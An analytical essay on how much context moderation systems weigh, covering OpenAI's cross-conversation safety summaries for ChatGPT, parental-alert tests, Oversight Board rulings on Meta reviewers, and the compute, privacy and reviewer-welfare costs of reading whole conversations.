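In May 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had become better at recognizing risk that builds up over time. According to *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the company trained the model to consider earlier signs of distress or harmful intent when it answers, focusing on suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

The update also covers warning signs spread across separate conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier conversations. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. For example, someone could hint on Monday that they want to hurt a coworker, then ask an innocent-looking question on Thursday about the coworker's commute. With a summary, the model can connect the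 two without rereading Monday's conversation.

In OpenAI's internal tests, safe responses improved by these amounts:

| Setting | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

The post gives no starting rates, so these numbers are hard to interpret. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a little worrying, because an error in a summary could affect how the model treats someone in a later conversation.

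This concerns the context the model uses when it writes a reply, so it falls just short of a statement that OpenAI now judges risk over whole conversations. It doesn't show which unit the company's monitoring systems label, or whether reading whole conversations would change the 2025 rates.

Outsiders can test parts of a deployed moderation system. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* described tests of the alerts that ChatGPT is supposed to send parents about dangerous chats. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. This is a clear failure from a parent's point of view, but the tests don't reveal its cause. The system could have judged messages one at a time, set a high threshold for alerts or treated new accounts differently.

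### What Meta's reviewers see

The best-documented case of missing context in human review involves a poem that an Instagram user in Argentina posted as eight images of text in January 2025. The poem criticized the government and called on readers to protest. The second image contained two slurs for gay men and trans women. Meta's automated system detected that image and sent it to a moderator, who could not see the other seven. The moderator removed it and put a strike on the user's account, and a second reviewer rejected the user's appeal.

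The user then appealed to the Oversight Board, a body that can overturn Meta's decisions. When the Board took up the case, Meta's policy experts read all eight images and restored the one that had been removed. According to the Board's ruling, *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina*, it was "virtually impossible" for the first reviewer to recognize from one image that the slurs were used in a permitted way. The Board had found the same problem in an earlier case about photographs of partially nude Indigenous women.

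However, the reversal doesn't show that the other seven images alone would have changed the moderator's decision. The experts had more context but also more freedom to interpret it. Meta generally tells its ordinary reviewers not to infer a writer's intent unless the text makes it clear. The Oversight Board concluded that either the narrow view or the restrictive guidance would have produced the wrong decision on its own, so showing a reviewer the whole poem won't help much if the rules prevent them from using it.

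Moderators also miss violations. About 40 Croatian-speaking moderators found that a cartoon did not violate the hate speech policy, though the Oversight Board read it as comparing ethnic Serbs to rats. The Board noted that comments under the post showed that viewers had understood the comparison. It attributed the moderators' decisions to their reading of the policy, which they apparently took to require an explicit comparison. The comments might have changed some moderators' minds, but this case is weaker evidence about context than the poem case.

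These cases can't show how common such errors are, because the Board chooses which appeals to hear. Outsiders also can't learn much about the reviewers' reasoning. According to Gizmodo, six of seven moderators decided wrongly in a dispute over posts about abortion, and Meta couldn't explain why because it doesn't require reviewers to record their reasons. In the poem case, Meta told the Board when reviewers can see all the images in a post, but refused to let the Board publish the answer.

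### Practical reasons for small units

The Board recommended that moderators be able to see every image in a post before deciding on any one of them. Meta replied in *Poem About Political Protests in Argentina* (2025) that it was assessing whether this was feasible. It argued that reviewers can judge many images without seeing the others, and that showing more images would lengthen reviews and could create backlogs. It might therefore give the extra context only to teams that specialize in difficult cases.

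Meta's point about most images is plausible, since showing the parent comment changed only about 5% of labels in random samples of online comments. But the time needed to read the context varies greatly. Eight short pieces of text take perhaps a minute to read, and the missing context in the poem case led to an appeal, a further review by experts and a Board ruling. A conversation with a chatbot can run to thousands of words, which take much longer to read.

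Computation is a bigger obstacle for live chat. A filter that rereads the previous 49 messages whenever someone sends a new one processes about 50 times as much text as one that checks only the new message, unless it can store and reuse its earlier work. Kaushik and Hasan recommend judging conversations but think it may be unsustainable for millions of users, so they suggest reserving it for people whose messages the filter has repeatedly blocked. This would probably catch many of the users who split up forbidden words, but it could miss a groomer who never writes anything the filter blocks.

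Roblox has to decide about each message before other players see it, so it can't wait for the rest of the conversation. That is a good reason to judge one message at a time, but not necessarily to ignore earlier messages. The filter could use a few of them as context and still decide only about the new one. It might then have detected that the "r" completed the request for a phone number.

Judging small units also lets a platform remove less content. In an earlier case, the Board said that removing an entire series of images would be disproportionate even if one of them had contained a forbidden slur. But removing one image can distort what remains, particularly if viewers can't tell that something is missing. Meta could judge each image after reading the whole post and then, as the Board suggested, let the user edit or delete the rest if removing an image changes the post's meaning.

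Privacy is the strongest argument against showing human reviewers more of a conversation. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people were reading real ChatGPT prompts, some with sensitive personal information, to help improve OpenAI's models. That work isn't moderation, but it raises a similar privacy problem. The full conversation around a message about a medication may include the person's diagnosis, employer and family troubles, even if the message itself reveals little. OpenAI's safety summaries reduce how much a system needs to carry over from one conversation to the next, but something still has to read the original conversation to write them.

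Moderation also strains reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that couldn't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. One member felt as if she were reading people's diaries for a living. If such a team had to read whole conversations, its members would read more distressing material per case and get through fewer cases each day.

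Another option is to let reviewers open the context when they think they need it, as the annotators of the white supremacist forum could. In one passage of the poem ruling, the Board asks for this kind of access. This approach saves time on obvious cases, but reviewers will open the context only if they suspect that something is missing. The moderator who saw two slurs in one image may have felt no need to look further.
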